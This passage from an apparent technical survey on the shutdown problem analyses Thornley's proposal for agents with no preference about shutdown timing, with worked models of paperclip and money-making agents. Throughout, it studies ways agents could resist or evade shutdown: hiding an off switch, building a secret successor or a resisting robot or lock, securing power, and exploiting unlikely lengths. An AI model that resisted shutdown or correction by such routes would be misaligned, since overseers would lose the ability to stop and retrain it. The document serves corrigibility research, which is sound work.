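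- *Nearest known result:* In the two-round example above, with a human who errs 10% of the time, the limit is about 11%. Garber and colleagues left play over several rounds to future work, and cite Freedman and Gleave (2022) on new reasons to avoid shutdown that may arise there. In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues left a related proof to later work. They show that honest messages are best for the human in a single game, except that a human who foresees their own mistake may gain by misleading the robot. They expect honesty to be best in repeated play.

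**When does more information for the human mean more deference?**

- *Assumptions:* The players have a common payoff, both are rational and neither can send messages. The human's observation becomes more informative, in the sense that the old one is a blurred version of the new one, and the robot's stays the same. If there are several optimal pairs, count the one in which the robot waits most often.
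- *To prove or refute:* Some condition on how the two observations relate to the state, and not on the payoffs, ensures that the robot never waits less often after the change. The condition should cover more than the case where the robot's observation is redundant.
- *Nearest known result:* Garber and colleagues' theorem on redundant observations covers that case. In their example with three versions, the two players' observations are independent of each other, so independence isn't enough.

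**When does a robot defer to several people who disagree?**

- *Assumptions:* The robot maximises the sum of several people's utilities and is unsure about each. Each person knows only their own utility and can exaggerate it in a message to the robot. They then vote on whether to stop it, and no money changes hands.
- *To prove or refute:* There is an exact condition on the voting rule and the robot's beliefs under which the robot accepts the result of the vote in every equilibrium, whatever people have told it beforehand.
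- *Nearest known result:* Without messages, the two conditions for deferring still apply, with the vote in place of the human's decision. Majority voting satisfies them if people's utilities are independent and all follow the same distribution, symmetric around zero. It can fail otherwise: if one person gains 10 and two people lose 1 each, a robot that knows this has a reason to ignore a vote of two to one. Benavoli and colleagues expect that people may try to deceive the robot when there are several of them, and in December 2025 they left that case to future work.

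## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

A robot in the off-switch game defers to people because it expects them to know something it doesn't. Thornley's proposal is meant to work even for an agent that has no such expectation and cares only about making paperclips. The proposal drops Completeness, the condition that makes a lack of preference rare in the Second Theorem, and its goal is an agent with no preference about when it is shut down.

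In 2024, Thornley proposed two separate principles for agents to satisfy, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) and Timestep Dominance. The 2025 paper on POST-agency, which Thornley last revised in July 2026, keeps POST and derives Neutrality, a close relative of Timestep Dominance, from POST and some further conditions.

### From trajectories to lotteries

POST has two parts:

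- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The fact-finding agent from the Second Theorem can therefore prefer five facts to four when both trajectories are short or both are long, while having a preferential gap in all 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. No improvement to either trajectory closes these gaps. A large enough raise would persuade most people to become a clown rather than an accountant, but a POST-agent wouldn't reliably choose a long trajectory with a million facts over a short one with none. Thornley sees no reason to think that preferential gaps have a maximum size.

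Trajectory length here means the time until the agent receives a shutdown signal. Being crushed by a car doesn't count as a shutdown signal, so a POST-agent can still prefer to avoid traffic.

Outside simple training environments, an agent chooses between lotteries. Thornley calls two lotteries *same-length* if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, *different-length* if they have no lengths in common, and *part-shared-length* if they have some but not all in common. The extended condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL), allows preferences only in the same-length case. Developers could train for it directly, but it also follows from POST and three other conditions:

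- *Negative Dominance*: an agent that prefers *X* to *Y* prefers some possible trajectory of *X* to some possible trajectory of *Y*.
- *Acyclicity*: the agent's preferences never run in a circle.
- *Non-Arbitrariness*: an agent with a preference between any two part-shared-length lotteries also has one in the clearest cases, where one option is better in nearly every state of the world and worse in none.

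Negative Dominance and POST together rule out preferences between different-length lotteries, because the agent doesn't prefer any trajectory in one lottery to any trajectory in the other. For part-shared-length lotteries, Thornley uses six options and three equally likely states of the world, with an agent that wants to make money.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
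| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Option A is better than B in the first two states, and the agent has no preference in the third because the lengths differ. If two states out of three count as "nearly every state", an agent with any part-shared-length preference must prefer A to B. By the same reasoning, it must prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F and F to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent has no part-shared-length preferences. Larger tables give the same result for stricter readings of "nearly every".

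### The proof of Neutrality

The other main ingredient is a condition Thornley calls If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free cone, a wheel decides the flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours. If the seller offered to bias the wheel for a dollar, you wouldn't pay.

In general, let *X* = *p*₁*X*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*X*ₙ and *Y* = *q*₁*Y*₁ + … + *q*ₙ*Y*ₙ, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has no preference between any two of the *X*ᵢ, weakly prefers *X*ᵢ to *Y*ᵢ for every *i*, and strictly prefers *X*ᵢ to *Y*ᵢ for at least one *i*. Then it prefers *X* to *Y*.

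Thornley expects training to produce this behaviour anyway. A coffee-fetching agent that bribes the barista to hand it one of two identical cups wastes its user's money, so developers will train it to stop.

Neutrality concerns two same-length lotteries *X* and *Y*. If the agent weakly prefers *X* to *Y* given each possible length, and strictly prefers it given at least one, then it reliably chooses *X*. Roughly, it never pays to shift probability between lengths. The proof goes like this:

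1. Split *X* by length, so that *X*₁ is what *X* gives if the agent has the shortest possible life, *X*₂ is what it gives at the next length, and so on. Split *Y* in the same way.
2. The two lotteries are same-length, so their parts match up and every part has positive probability.
3. Any two parts of *X* have different lengths, so by POSL the agent has no preference between them.
4. By assumption, the agent weakly prefers each part of *X* to the matching part of *Y*, and strictly prefers at least one.
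5. The condition against costly shifts then implies that it prefers *X* to *Y*.

However, the condition as stated in the January 2026 version of the paper is too strong, because it conflicts with POSL. Let *X*₁ be a short life with five paperclips. Let *X*₂ be an even chance of a short or a long life, with no paperclips in either. These are part-shared-length lotteries, so the agent has no preference between them. Let *Y*₁ be a short life with four paperclips, and let *Y*₂ be the same as *X*₂. Now compare

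*X* = 0.2*X*₁ + 0.8*X*₂

*Y* = 0.8*Y*₁ + 0.2*Y*₂

The condition implies that the agent prefers *X*, since five paperclips are better than four and the other parts are identical. But given a short life, *X* yields five paperclips a third of the time, or 1.67 on average, while *Y* yields four paperclips eight ninths of the time, or 3.56 on average. Given a long life, both yield none. If the agent wants more paperclips on average for each length of life, Neutrality implies that it prefers *Y*. The agent cannot have both preferences, because it would have to reliably choose *X* over *Y* and also *Y* over *X*.

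The condition can be repaired by applying it only when the parts of *X* have no lengths in common. The proof of Neutrality uses only that case, so it still works. The repaired condition is also consistent with POSL, because an agent that adds up its expected utility at each length, without weighting by probability, satisfies both. (Such an agent also satisfies Neutrality+, the stronger condition that completes Thornley's proposal.) Thornley also mentions an unpublished derivation of Neutrality directly from POST, by Sami Petersen. It compares lotteries within groups of trajectories that have no preferential gaps between them. For a POST-agent with no gaps among same-length trajectories, each group consists of all the trajectories of one length.

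### Fewer paperclips, but more at each length

In Thornley's main example, people want to shut down an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows this, it makes one paperclip at the first step and has a 0.1 chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip, but it has a 0.9 chance of surviving.

| | Short life | Long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
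| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting does at each possible length of its life. The chess robot that hid its switch to raise its expected number of games from 6 to 7.4 would also leave the switch alone if it were neutral, because hiding it means playing two games instead of three in a short life and eight instead of nine in a long one.

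Thorstad compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail, overlooking that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar objection by arguing that such reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST-agent has no matching preference between a short life with one paperclip and a long life with two, because the lives differ in length, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

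But Thorstad also objects that neutrality reduces performance, and this objection is harder to answer. In his example, an agent collecting coins on a grid can press a button that extends its run from two steps to five. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the long one. Extending the run is part of doing this job well, but the agent treats it the same way it treats resisting shutdown.

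In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents to choose randomly between lengths in this way, and report that the trained agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down.

### When resisting costs nothing

Neutrality keeps an agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting leaves it worse off in some way. Thornley calls this premise Resisting Shutdown is Costly. It requires that for every available way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that keeps the same lengths of time before shutdown possible, is at least as good for the agent at each length, and is better at one or more. An agent that never chooses an option when it prefers another available one will then never resist. Given a matching premise about seeking shutdown, it also won't try to get the shutdown button pressed.

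The argument for the premise is that resisting shutdown uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have put toward its goal. In 2024 Thornley hypothesized that this is true in all cases, but the later paper claims it only for almost all cases.

A commenter on the 2024 essay asked about a persuasive agent that can word a sentence in two ways. Both serve its goal equally well, but one leaves the user more reluctant to press the shutdown button. Thornley replied that the agent would have no preference and would choose at random, so it wouldn't reliably delay shutdown. This is reassuring only if the choices that delay shutdown roughly balance those that hasten it. If most of the useful wordings also make the user more reluctant, choosing at random will still delay shutdown.

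If an agent has no preference about when it is shut down, even a weak trained aversion to resisting shutdown would be enough to keep it from resisting when its options are otherwise equal, because it places no value on running longer. In an ordinary agent, the aversion would have to outweigh everything the agent could gain from running longer.

Suppose the best site for a paperclip factory happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. If the agent builds there, nobody can reach the button. But the agent has put every resource into making paperclips, so no alternative is better at any length, and the premise fails.

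Thornley replies that this resistance is accidental. If the button were somewhere else, the agent would leave it alone, so developers can install several ways to shut it down and rely on the agent not blocking them all by chance. This seems right for buttons scattered at random, but some ways of stopping an agent cut off something it needs for its work. A factory needs electricity, so an agent that owns one has an ordinary business reason to secure the power supply, which people would also want to cut in an emergency. The definition of length makes this worse, because unless cutting the power counts as a shutdown signal, the agent will treat it as an accident, like being hit by a car, and use resources to prevent it. A neutral agent also won't move its factory even slightly to keep the button clear unless it has some other reason to.

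**Survival as evidence of power.** In the other exception, the agent thinks that if it resisted and survived, it would have to be powerful, and could make ten paperclips at the second step. Allowing shutdown still gives one paperclip in a short life and three in a long one, while resisting gives none in a short life and ten in a long one. Neither option is at least as good as the other at both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't apply. Under Neutrality+, an agent that adds the unweighted figures resists, because ten is more than four. Causal decision theory doesn't help, because the agent treats the length of its life, not its choice, as evidence of its power.

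Thornley gives four reasons not to worry much about this:

- Surviving after allowing shutdown is good news too, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals.
- Surviving after very little resistance is stronger evidence of power than surviving after a lot, so the agent will resist only feebly.
- The evidence matters less as the agent learns how powerful it is.
- People can make resistance more costly, for example by refusing to trade with agents that resist.

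A small model helps to test these replies. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent makes 20 paperclips at the second step and a weak one makes none. People press the button with probability 0.9. An agent that resists fully gives up the one paperclip available at the first step, and defeats a press if it is strong but not if it is weak. An agent that resists slightly gives up a tenth of a paperclip, and defeats a press 1% of the time if it is strong.

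| | Chance of a long life | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.10 | 1 | 11 |
| Resist slightly | 0.10 | 0.9 | 11.3 |
| Resist fully | 0.55 | 0 | 18.2 |

The second reply fails here. An agent that barely resists and survives learns mainly that nobody pressed the button, which is little evidence of its strength. In Thornley's illustration, feeble resistance raises the chance of survival only from 0.1 to 0.1001, so it accounts for about one survival in a thousand. Surviving after full resistance is much better evidence of strength. Neutrality allows any of the three actions in the model, and an agent that adds up the unweighted figures resists fully.

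The third reply holds up better. An agent that knows it is strong expects 21 paperclips in a long life if it allows shutdown and 20 if it resists, so allowing shutdown is again better for both lengths of life. But in this model, that is true only if the agent's confidence that it is strong is above about 94% or below about 0.6%.

The other two replies appeal to good news about people's attitudes and to a penalty for resisting. Either would have to be large enough to close a gap of about 7.2 paperclips in the long life. Designers would then have to know how large a penalty to set. Ordinary trained aversions have the same problem, which Thornley hoped to avoid.

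### Lengths that are nearly impossible

Neutrality applies only when both options allow exactly the same trajectory lengths. If one option guaranteed a short trajectory and the other a long one, a POST-agent would choose at random, so it would sometimes resist shutdown.

Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces such a choice. Suppose the agent gave some length zero probability after taking some action. If it updates its beliefs in the standard way, no later evidence could make it consider that length possible, and it might bet everything it has against that length in return for nothing. It should therefore give every length at least a tiny probability, whatever action it takes.

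This is a good argument against being certain, but a real program may round very small probabilities to zero or ignore unlikely outcomes to save time. Let *d* be the probability of early shutdown if the agent resists. If *d* is positive, however small, a neutral agent allows shutdown when resisting uses up resources. If the program rounds *d* to zero, the lotteries for resisting and allowing shutdown are only part-shared-length, so the agent has no preference between them and sometimes resists. Rounding is therefore most harmful when the available resistance is most effective, because *d* is then smallest.

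The six options in the earlier table show that the agent can't, in general, choose by comparing options only at the lengths of life they share. At the one length A and B share, A gives $3 and B gives $2, so the agent would prefer A to B, and continuing with the same rule completes a cycle of preferences. Restricting the rule to cases where the unshared length is very unlikely doesn't help. The cycle remains even if B and F have only a tiny chance of a long life and C and E only a tiny chance of a short one, because neutrality alone implies the preferences for B over C and for E over F, however much probability moves between lengths.

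A one-sided rule avoids circular preferences. Under this rule, the agent also prefers *X* to *Y* when *X* leaves more lengths possible, is at least as good at every length that *Y* leaves possible, and is better at one of them. Switching to an option preferred under this rule always adds possible lengths, and switching based on the preferences that Neutrality supplies never removes any, so the agent never returns to where it started. The rule gives up POSL, but it handles cases where resisting makes early shutdown impossible. It doesn't handle cases where allowing shutdown makes a short life certain and resisting keeps a long one possible. A mirror-image rule would cover those cases, but an agent that follows both rules has circular preferences again.

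Even when every trajectory length remains possible, a very unlikely one can determine what the agent does. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised this problem in comments on Thornley's 2024 essay. Suppose a paperclip-making agent wants to build a successor with no shutdown button, and can do so openly or in secret. If it builds openly, people will almost certainly shut the agent down, but a neutral agent considers what happens if they don't. They might still fight the successor, in which case secrecy would have been better. So Neutrality doesn't rule out secrecy, even though secrecy also helps the agent avoid shutdown.

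Thornley replied that people who saw what the agent was doing and didn't shut it down would probably be willing to cooperate. Greenblatt thought it very unclear why people would hold back in such an unlikely situation. Suppose the successor makes 100 paperclips if people accept it, 20 if they fight it, and 90 if the agent builds it in secret. Given that the agent survives, working openly is better only if the chance of acceptance is above 87.5%. Training would almost never include a case from which the agent could learn this number.

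Thornley also pointed out that expected utility maximisers have to consider unlikely events too, and that both kinds of agent can use rules of thumb. But an expected utility maximiser gives a one-in-a-billion event very little weight, so a bad estimate of what would follow usually does no harm. For a neutral agent, such an event can determine whether Neutrality applies.

### Whose probabilities count

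Greenblatt also asked whose probabilities determine what an agent gets at each length. If they are the agent's own beliefs, developers don't know exactly what to train for, because they can't read those beliefs, which may not be coherent anyway. If they are the real chances in the environment, the agent often won't know whether one action is better than another at every length.

Thornley chose to use the agent's beliefs. He argued that developers can be confident the agent holds certain beliefs because it couldn't perform well in training without them. For example, a capable agent will know that resisting shutdown uses resources it could have spent on its task. Developers can therefore build training environments where resisting is worse at every trajectory length and expect the agent to recognize this.

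This is the better choice, since an agent can act only on what it believes. But the theorem then doesn't protect people from an agent that wrongly believes resisting would help it at some length. Suppose the agent's estimate of what each action yields at each length is off by less than some amount *r*. If resisting really yields at least 2*r* less than allowing shutdown at every length, the agent will still believe that allowing is better at every length. In the main paperclip example, resisting yields one fewer paperclip at each length, so the agent allows shutdown as long as its estimates are off by less than half a paperclip. In the survival model, the error could easily be larger than that, because the agent's estimate for a long life depends on what it infers from having survived.

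### Open questions

**Can a different way of conditioning on length close the evidence-of-power case?**

- *Assumptions:* The agent satisfies POST, is unsure how powerful it is, and may treat surviving as evidence about this. Resisting uses resources that it could have spent on its goal. Every action leaves every length possible.
- *To prove or refute:* There is a way of working out what each action yields at each length under which allowing shutdown is always at least as good and sometimes better, and some plausible condition on preferences implies that the agent chooses accordingly. A refutation would show that any such method makes the agent accept bets that lose on its real beliefs.
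- *Nearest known result:* A causal method works in the model above. It asks what the agent would make if something outside its control fixed its length, so survival says nothing about strength. In a long life, allowing then gives 11 paperclips and full resistance gives 10. But the proof of Neutrality doesn't carry over, because it needs the figures for each length to average out to the real lottery. Full resistance really yields 10 paperclips on average, while the causal figures average 5.5.

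**How much survives when some lengths are nearly impossible?**

- *Assumptions:* The agent treats any length with a probability below some fixed limit as impossible. It satisfies POST, and it satisfies Neutrality whenever two options leave the same lengths possible. Its preferences never run in a circle.
- *To prove or refute:* Some rule for part-shared-length lotteries makes the agent allow shutdown whenever resisting is worse at every length that both options leave possible. The rule has to work both when resisting rules out a short life and when allowing rules out a long one, so it must use some fact about real shutdown decisions that excludes circles like the one from A to F.
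- *Nearest known result:* The six options show that no such rule works for all lotteries. Either one-sided rule avoids circles but covers only one of the two cases.

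## What goes wrong when an agent ignores its chance of shutdown

A neutral agent won't give anything up to stay on, but Neutrality doesn't settle many of its ordinary decisions. Thornley imagines an agent that wants as much money as possible in its user's bank account. It can exploit, which adds $1 now and nothing later, or invest, which adds nothing now and $3 at the next step. Whichever it chooses, there is a 0.01 chance that people shut it down before the second step.

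| | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | 1 |
| Invest | 0 | 3 |

Exploiting is better than investing if the agent's life is short, and worse if it is long. Neutrality applies only when one option is at least as good as another at every length of life, so an agent could satisfy Neutrality and still never invest.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Take two lotteries *X* and *Y* that leave the same finite set of lengths possible. Let *X*ₗ be what *X* gives if the agent's life has length *l*, and let *u*ₗ(*X*ₗ) be its expected utility. The agent reliably chooses *X* over *Y* if

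Σ *u*ₗ(*X*ₗ) > Σ *u*ₗ(*Y*ₗ)

An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. This agent only adds the terms. Investing scores 3 and exploiting scores 2, so the agent invests. It can have accurate beliefs about its chance of shutdown, but it doesn't use them when it chooses.

### Putting different lengths on one scale

The formula adds up utilities from lives of different lengths, although the agent has no preference between such lives. This leaves open why a dollar in a short life should be worth as much as a dollar in a long one.

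Among lotteries over lives of a single length, the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which give it a utility function for that length. The axioms don't fix an exchange rate between one length and another. Thornley fixes it with a method borrowed from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which uses two gambles:

- *Early*: an even chance of a short life with $1 or a long life with nothing.
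- *Late*: an even chance of a short life with nothing or a long life with $1.

Both gambles leave the same lengths possible, so the agent may compare them. If it is indifferent, the extra dollar counts equally at both lengths. Developers would train it to choose between the gambles at random, but to reliably choose whichever one is improved, for example when Early pays $2. Without that second behavior, the lack of preference might be a preferential gap rather than indifference. Thornley proves that one such pair of gambles fixes the exchange rate for all lotteries at those two lengths.

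The derivation of Neutrality+ uses Neutrality, Transitivity and a weak independence condition. The condition is that replacing part of a lottery with an equally good part makes no difference, as long as both parts give each length the same probability. (It has the same name as the indifference-shifting condition in the First Theorem, but it is a different condition.) With Invest as *X* and Exploit as *Y*, the proof goes like this:

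1. If *X* were at least as good as *Y* at every length and better at one, Neutrality would settle the matter. It isn't, because Invest gives nothing in a short life.
2. Construct a lottery *A* that gives every length the same probability. It should be slightly worse than *X*, but its total should still be higher than *Y*'s. Nothing in a short life and $2.50 in a long one will do. By Neutrality, the agent prefers *X* to *A*.
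3. Move utility within *A* from one length to the other. The exchange rate and the independence condition make the agent indifferent to this. Moving 1.25 gives *A*\*, which pays $1.25 at both lengths.
4. *A*\* is better than Exploit at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers *A*\* to *Y*.
5. By Transitivity, it prefers *X* to *Y*.

The exchange rate doesn't have to be one to one. Suppose investing paid only $1.50. The agent would then exploit, because 2 is more than 1.5, although investing would bring in about $1.49 on average and exploiting only $1. To avoid this, developers can train the agent to count a dollar in a short life as 1/99 of a dollar in a long one. It then acts as if early shutdown had a probability of 0.01, and it invests. (If infinitely many lengths are possible, the weights also have to shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.)

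But training fixes these weights, and the chance of shutdown can change afterwards. If the owner announces that early shutdown is now 99% likely, the agent still invests, and earns 1.5 cents on average instead of $1. Thornley criticises Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for investing when they will almost certainly shut down before the investment pays off. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has the same fault whenever its weights are out of date.

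### An agent that shutdown can't deter

Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at each moment. That person would still save for the future, but might also be quite reckless. In his example, the money-making agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it makes another $100.

| | Chance of a long life | Short life | Long life | Expected money |
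|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.99 | 1 | 101 | 100 |
| Steal | 0.01 | 2 | 102 | 3 |

Stealing is better by a dollar at both lengths, so every neutral agent steals, whatever weights its developers chose.

Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but points out that any agent whose goals differ from ours will sometimes do things we don't like. A neutral agent at least lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it. If they teach it to care about the law, so that stealing is worth 0 at the first step instead of 2, working becomes better at both lengths. Developers would have to get POST right on the first attempt, but they could correct everything else later.

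Neutrality helps this plan in one way. The agent won't give up anything to hide a theft if hiding it only makes shutdown less likely, so people will probably notice the theft. But they will notice only after it happens, and retraining doesn't undo the harm. The threat of shutdown would stop an ordinary agent from stealing here, but it has no effect on a neutral one.

Thornley also claims that repeated retraining can remove all the bad effects of recklessness, which seems too strong. Suppose a robot has a thermal switch that usually shuts it down if its motor runs hot, and that running hot earns $2 at the first step instead of $1, with the other numbers unchanged. The only harm from running hot is that the robot will probably lose the next $100. Developers could train the robot to dislike running hot, but then it would also run cool on machines without a switch. If they train it to dislike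 running hot only on machines with a switch, it has a reason to remove the switch, because it can then earn the extra dollar at every length.

### How much performance an agent can lose

Thorstad argues that the loss of performance has no upper limit. In his coin-collecting grid, the agent can reach some coins only by pressing a button that extends its run. Designers can place any number of coins there, but an agent that chooses at random between run lengths will still press the button only half the time. He calls this loss a safety tax, and thinks an overly pessimistic view of why agents resist shutdown may lead developers to accept it unnecessarily.

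The usefulness measure in Cullen and colleagues' experiments doesn't capture this loss. It compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length, so a perfect short run gets the maximum score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would better fit the ordinary idea of usefulness. But an agent that did well on that measure would have to prefer long runs, which would violate POST.

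In Thorstad's example, the agent can choose with certainty how long it runs before shutdown. Thornley expects competent agents to think that every length is possible whatever they do, in which case they don't choose at random. This can make the loss worse. If pressing the button takes time that the agent could have spent collecting a coin, pressing leaves it with fewer coins at each length, so a neutral agent never presses it.

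The choice between working and stealing leads to the same conclusion. If the second step pays *M* instead of $100, working yields 1 + 0.99*M* on average and stealing yields 2 + 0.01*M*. Every neutral agent therefore gives up 0.98*M* − 1, which grows without limit as *M* does.

So Thorstad is right that the loss has no general limit, but it can be bounded if the agent has only limited influence on its chance of shutdown. Suppose no payoff is negative, and the probability of each length differs by at most a factor of *k* between the agent's options. If *X* is at least as good as *Y* at every length, each length contributes at least 1/*k* as much to *X*'s expected value as to *Y*'s. An agent that follows Neutrality therefore keeps at least 1/*k* of the expected value it could have had. If *k* is 1.1, that is 91%. In the choice between working and stealing, *k* is 99, so the agent is guaranteed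 only about 1%, though it actually keeps 3%.

If an owner shuts a robot down on a fixed schedule, *k* is 1 and the robot loses nothing by being neutral in a choice of this kind. In most jobs, though, people keep an agent that works well and switch off one that doesn't, so its choices have a large effect on how long it runs.

### A robot that resists on the agent's behalf

Neutral agents can also manage the news, as agents with utility indifference do. In Thornley's example, the money-making agent sees a coin toss at the first step, and earns $1 at each of the first two steps whatever the result. After a bad toss, it makes nothing at the third step. After a good toss, it would make $3, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss is good. (The paper's text mixes up heads and tails, but its lotteries fit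 this version.)

| | Bad toss, long life: $2 | Good toss, short life: $2 | Good toss, long life: $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Build | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A short life is worth $2 either way. The averages for a long life are

Don't build: (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.5

Build: (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 ≈ 3.33

A neutral agent builds the robot if it costs nothing. The agent doesn't value a longer life as such, but the robot changes which of the agent's possible lives are long. The toss is good in a sixth of the long lives without the robot and in four ninths with it.

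Once the toss comes up good, the agent no longer has a reason to resist. All its remaining possible lives follow a good toss, so resisting can't improve the mixture and only uses up resources. The agent can therefore manage the news only by binding itself, or something it controls, in advance.

Binding itself usually costs something. If the agent pays *c* for the robot at the first step, it has *c* less at both lengths. Under Neutrality+ it doesn't build if

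(2 − *c*) + (3.33 − *c*) < 2 + 2.5

so any cost above about 0.42 deters it. Thornley uses a cost of $1, which is more than enough. But the threshold depends on the weights and the stakes. If a long life counts 99 times as much as a short one, the threshold rises to about 0.83, so weights that make an agent willing to invest can also make it harder to deter. And if a good toss leads to a payment of *G* instead of $3, the threshold with equal weights is 5*G*/36, which is about $42 for a payment of $300. When the agent considers resisting directly, any cost that makes it worse off at every length is enough, however high the stakes are.

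There is a simple limit on what the agent can gain from one toss. Suppose a good toss is worth *D* more than a bad one at some length, and the commitment multiplies the odds of a good toss at that length by at most *r*. If good tosses made up a share *q* of lives of that length, their new share is at most *rq*/(1 − *q* + *rq*). The increase is largest when *q* is 1/(1 + √*r*), so the average at that length rises by at most

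*D*(√*r* − 1)/(√*r* + 1)

In the example, *D* is 3 and *r* is 4, so the limit is 1. The actual rise is 0.83. If the first-step cost is above the limit for every length, it deters the agent even if nobody knows *q*.

### How reassuring are the costs?

Thornley expects commitments like this to take a lot of resources. If the agent copied itself, the copy would be neutral too and wouldn't resist shutdown. To get a helper that resists, it would probably have to train one with different preferences. In an online comment, Thornley concedes that POST alone doesn't rule out an agent building such helpers. But resisting shutdown may not require another agent. A lock that bolts the control room door after a good toss would take far fewer resources to make.

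The agent also has no reason to pay for secrecy that only reduces its chance of shutdown. Thornley compares a hidden robot that costs $1 with a visible one that costs 50 cents but makes immediate shutdown 99% likely. The agent builds the visible one because it saves 50 cents at each later length. This is reassuring if people respond by shutting the agent down. But if they might dismantle the robot and leave the agent running, the agent could have reason to pay for secrecy, as in Greenblatt's example of the secret successor.

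Thornley finally replies that the agent can usually do better by arranging to shut itself down after bad news. Suppose a device shuts the agent down after 99% of bad tosses. Nearly all the remaining long lives then follow a good toss, and their average value is 4.86. Adding the robot raises that average only to 4.96, so with equal weights the agent won't pay more than about 5 cents for the robot.

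He describes a commitment to shut down on all but the very best news as fairly benign. The commitment is safe, but the owner gets very little work done. If a job is equally likely to be worth any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, an agent that continues only when it is worth $100 earns $1 on average, compared with $50.50 if it always continues. The commitment also violates the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown.

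The reply also fails when the bad news is only that a payment will be late. Suppose a client pays $5 at either the first step or the second, with equal chances, and people shut the agent down between the two steps half the time. A long life is always worth $5, but a short life is worth $2.50 on average, because half of the short lives end before the payment arrives. The agent would gain nothing by shutting itself down when the payment is late, because that would add unpaid short lives. A lock that cuts the chance of shutdown to 0.1 when the payment is late raises the average value of a short life to $4.17. If the agent weights short and long lives equally, it would pay up to 83 cents for that lock.

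In longer problems, it is hard even to work out what a neutral agent would do. For each length, the agent considers an average over only some of the possible runs. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) studies such averages. In its example, a fair coin decides whether a run earns *r* and reaches its goal, or arrives at a choice between going to the goal for no reward and gambling. Each round of gambling earns 1 but has an even chance of ending the run in failure, and failed runs don't count towards the average.

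If the agent always goes straight to the goal, the average is *r*/2. If it gambles until it fails, the bad runs are left out of the average, which rises to *r*. Shutting down on bad news raises the average in the same way. The best plan is to gamble for *r* + 2 rounds and then go to the goal, so the right number of rounds depends on a reward that the agent can no longer earn. If it recalculated after a bad toss, it would never want to stop gambling, because each extra round raises the average of the runs that succeed. Baier and colleagues prove that checking whether any plan beats a given average is PSPACE-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely.

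### Why neutral agents violate Independence

Under the Independence axiom of expected utility theory, an agent that prefers *X* to *Y* must also prefer a mixture of *X* and *Z* to the same mixture of *Y* and *Z*. Thornley uses three lotteries to show that neutral agents violate this axiom.

| | Short life | Long life |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | $1 (probability 0.8) | $6 (probability 0.2) |
| *Y* | $1 (probability 0.2) | $5 (probability 0.8) |
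| *Z* | – | $1 (probability 1) |

A neutral agent prefers *X* to *Y*, because they are equally good in a short life and *X* is better in a long one. Now let a fair coin decide whether the agent gets *Z* or the other lottery. A short life is still worth $1 in both mixtures. The averages for a long life are

Half *X*, half *Z*: (0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.6 ≈ 1.83

Half *Y*, half *Z*: (0.4 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) / 0.9 ≈ 2.78

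The agent now prefers the mixture with *Y*. *Y* leads to a long life more often than *X* does, so it does more to raise the average that *Z* lowers. The derivation of Neutrality+ avoids a contradiction because its independence condition covers only lotteries that give each length the same probability, and *X* and *Y* don't. Violating Independence may also let others exploit an agent through a series of trades.

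### Open questions

**How much can an agent gain by committing in advance to resist shutdown?**

- *Assumptions:* The agent satisfies Neutrality+ and receives several pieces of news over time. Before any news arrives, it can commit to resist shutdown or to shut itself down after any sequence of news. A commitment to shut down fails with a small probability δ. The difference in value between better and worse news never shrinks as the agent's life gets longer.
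- *To prove or refute:* There is a general bound on what the agent gains by adding commitments to resist to its best plan for shutting itself down, and the bound goes to zero as δ does.
- *Nearest known result:* The limit above covers one toss with two results. In the coin example, with δ at 0.01, the robot adds only 0.11 to the value of a long life. The late payment shows that the last assumption is needed. Baier and colleagues' hardness result suggests looking for a bound instead of an exact formula.

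**How much usefulness must a neutral agent give up?**

- *Assumptions:* An agent makes up to *n* choices in a row and follows the plan it prefers at the start. Each choice changes the chance of shutdown at that step, and the chance of surviving it, by at most a factor of *k*. No payoff is negative. Developers fix the agent's weights before they know which environment of this kind it will face.
- *To prove or refute:* Some choice of weights guarantees the agent a share of the best possible expected payoff that depends on *k* but not on *n*. A family of environments in which every neutral agent's share shrinks towards zero as *n* grows would refute this.
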